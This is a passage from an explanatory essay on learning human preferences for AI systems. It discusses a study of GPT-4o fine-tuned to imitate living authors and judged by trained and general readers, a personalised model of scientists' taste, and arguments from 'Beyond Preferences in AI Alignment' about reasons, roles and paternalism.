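For a second set of comparisons, Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the copy to write the excerpt from the description. This training used no preference labels or rubric.

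The study reports its results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger than they were. Each ratio is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human passage, so a ratio of 1.87 means readers chose the AI passage 58% of the time. The table converts the odds ratios into shares.

| Share choosing the AI passage | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
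| Better written, AI prompted only | 27% | 57% |
| Better written, AI trained on the author | 58% | 70% |
| Closer in style, AI prompted only | 29% | 51% |
| Closer in style, AI trained on the author | 74% | 80% |

Before the extra training, trained readers and general readers disagreed about which passages were better written. Three trained readers and 19 general readers judged each pair, so pooling all the judgements would give the AI passages about 53% of the votes. A reward model trained on that pool would learn to slightly favour prose that the trained readers rejected nearly three times out of four.

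The trained readers also agreed with one another much more than general readers did. Their agreement about quality was 0.41 before the extra training and 0.67 after it (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for general readers. A developer who wants predictable labels would prefer the trained readers. But, as with Pirsig's students, their agreement may reflect only similar training.

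The extra training raised the AI's share among trained readers from 27% to 58%, so a model can learn much of what these readers value from examples, without anyone stating it. Part of the improvement seems to have come from removing faults. A detection program flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written, but only 3% of those produced after the training. Clichés helped to explain why trained readers disliked the flagged prompted passages, but no longer had a clear effect after the training.

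The examples already reflected judgements of quality, since doctoral students of English literature had picked the 50 authors and about two-thirds of those authors had won a major prize. A developer who trains a model on such books doesn't have to ask evaluators what is good, but relies instead on earlier verdicts from publishers, prize juries and teachers. Hume similarly relied on earlier verdicts when he cited Homer's lasting reputation as evidence of quality.

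The study doesn't show that AI writes better fiction than trained writers. The writers were imitating someone else's style, and 450 words are too few to test a plot or an ending that depends on an early clue. Each specially trained model contributed only one passage, so the later results come from just 30 AI texts. Readers also had to justify each choice in two or three sentences, which may have led them to favour qualities that are easy to describe in some cases. The models are old, so today's models might do better from a prompt alone.

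### Learning one scientist's taste

A developer can avoid choosing between groups by learning each person's taste separately. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried this with seven quantum algorithms researchers. Each compared 15 pairs of research proposals for training and ten more for testing.

The method resembles the equations that psychologists fitted to clinicians, with a language model scoring the cues. The model gives each proposal between 0 and 3 points on six criteria, including novelty, generality and parsimony. A shared set of weights then predicts which proposal researchers would prefer, and each person's choices adjust those weights:

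$$U = (w_{\text{shared}} + \Delta w_{\text{person}}) \cdot (s_A - s_B) + \text{rules}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two proposals' lists of scores, and a positive $U$ means the person should prefer A. The rules adjust the result in particular circumstances, and some of these rules are personal too. Suppose A scores 3 for novelty and 1 for generality, B scores 1 and 3, and their other scores are equal. Two researchers can accept all these scores and still choose differently because one cares more about novelty.

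To learn the shared part, Fan and colleagues gave a second language model information about what happened after each proposal, such as the finished paper and its citations. This model revised the instructions for the first model, which had only the information available at the time. A panel of language models, rather than people, supplied the shared preferences that the method starts from.

Fan and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if it stayed correct when the two proposals swapped places, and gave more weight to choices the researcher felt sure about. Their method scored 0.693, compared with 0.642 for the best competing method. The shared model scored 0.680 without any personal information. The seven researchers made only 70 test comparisons in total, so the gain of 0.013 over the shared model amounts to about one comparison.

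Personal feedback helped more with a smaller language model. The score rose from 0.538 with no feedback to 0.648 after 13 choices, but had fallen to 0.613 by 15. A person's own choices may be most useful when the shared model is weak, but the sample is too small to be sure.

There is better evidence that the researchers' tastes differ. Two of them made opposite choices on some of the same pairs, and no shared model can predict both choices. The full method recovered more of these conflicting choices than a version that only adjusted the weights.

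In a separate trial, 20 researchers from several fields explored proposals that the system ranked for them. For some pairs of proposals, the system's ranking disagreed with that of a language model that had simply read the researcher's history. When the researcher showed more interest in one proposal of such a pair, it was the system's choice 68% of the time. The trial didn't compare the personal ranking with the shared one, so it can't show how much personalisation added.

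A personal model suits a scientist choosing her own next project. It is less helpful to a journal editor, whose decisions affect every author and reader. Even if the editor had an accurate model of each reader's taste, the journal would still have to publish one set of papers for all of them.

### Preferences, reasons and roles

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should stop treating preferences as the basic thing a model should learn. It calls preference a "thin" concept because it records that one option ranks above another but not why. People construct their preferences from reasons and richer concepts such as beauty, humour and helpfulness. Without those reasons, the paper argues, a model is unlikely to generalise to new cases in ways that people would endorse.

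Our evaluator might choose a story because it is funny, while her colleague rejects it because a funny story doesn't suit a memorial issue of the magazine. They may agree completely about how funny it is. If the labels record only their choices, this looks like a difference in taste, and a reward model trained on them could wrongly learn that readers disagree about how funny the story is.

Tan and colleagues also doubt that people can always rank two options. One story may be very funny and another deeply moving, and a reader may think that neither is better but also that they aren't equally good. If she thought they were exactly equal, slightly improving a joke in the funny story should make her prefer it, but often it wouldn't. A forced choice still produces a label, and the reward model scores both stories on the same scale.

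Tan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in stages. A person evaluates the options under separate concepts, weighs those evaluations against one another where she can, and then chooses. Fan and colleagues' method has a similar structure, but its weighted sum always ranks the options unless their totals tie, whereas Tan and colleagues would let a model leave some options unranked. They also object to treating concepts such as novelty as simple features, because judging whether a paper is novel means comparing it with everything already known in its field.

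"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning AI systems with standards that suit their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. Kant's view of adherent beauty was similar in one respect, since he thought we judge a church partly by what a church is for. Specifying a role could settle some disputes about stories. In the study of trained and general readers, "better written" might have meant more original to some people and easier to read to others. The two groups might have agreed more often if they had been asked which passage suited a literary magazine, or which suited a holiday paperback.

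There is still a good case for preferences, because they may be the least paternalistic evidence available. A developer who learns from people's choices doesn't need to tell them what they ought to enjoy, and the general readers who preferred the AI passages weren't mistaken about which ones they liked. A written standard of good prose may replace readers' taste with that of the people who drafted it, and those who argue well are likely to have too much influence on the draft. Reasons are also harder to collect than choices, and the choice-blindness experiments showed that people can invent them.

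Tan and colleagues can reply that their standards need the agreement of the people affected, so nobody would simply impose them. Pooling preferences also involves some paternalism, because someone decides which question to ask, whom to ask and how to combine the answers. The 40% who wanted story B get story A almost every time. But the developer of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can't negotiate with all of them, and the users' representatives may disagree as much as the evaluators did.

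The case for following people's preferences is strongest when they bear the consequences of their own choices. If a reader likes stories that a trained critic would find full of clichés, a recommendation service has no good reason to withhold them. The case is much weaker for a program that marks pupils' stories in an exam, because the pupils didn't choose the standard it applies and have a strong claim to written criteria.
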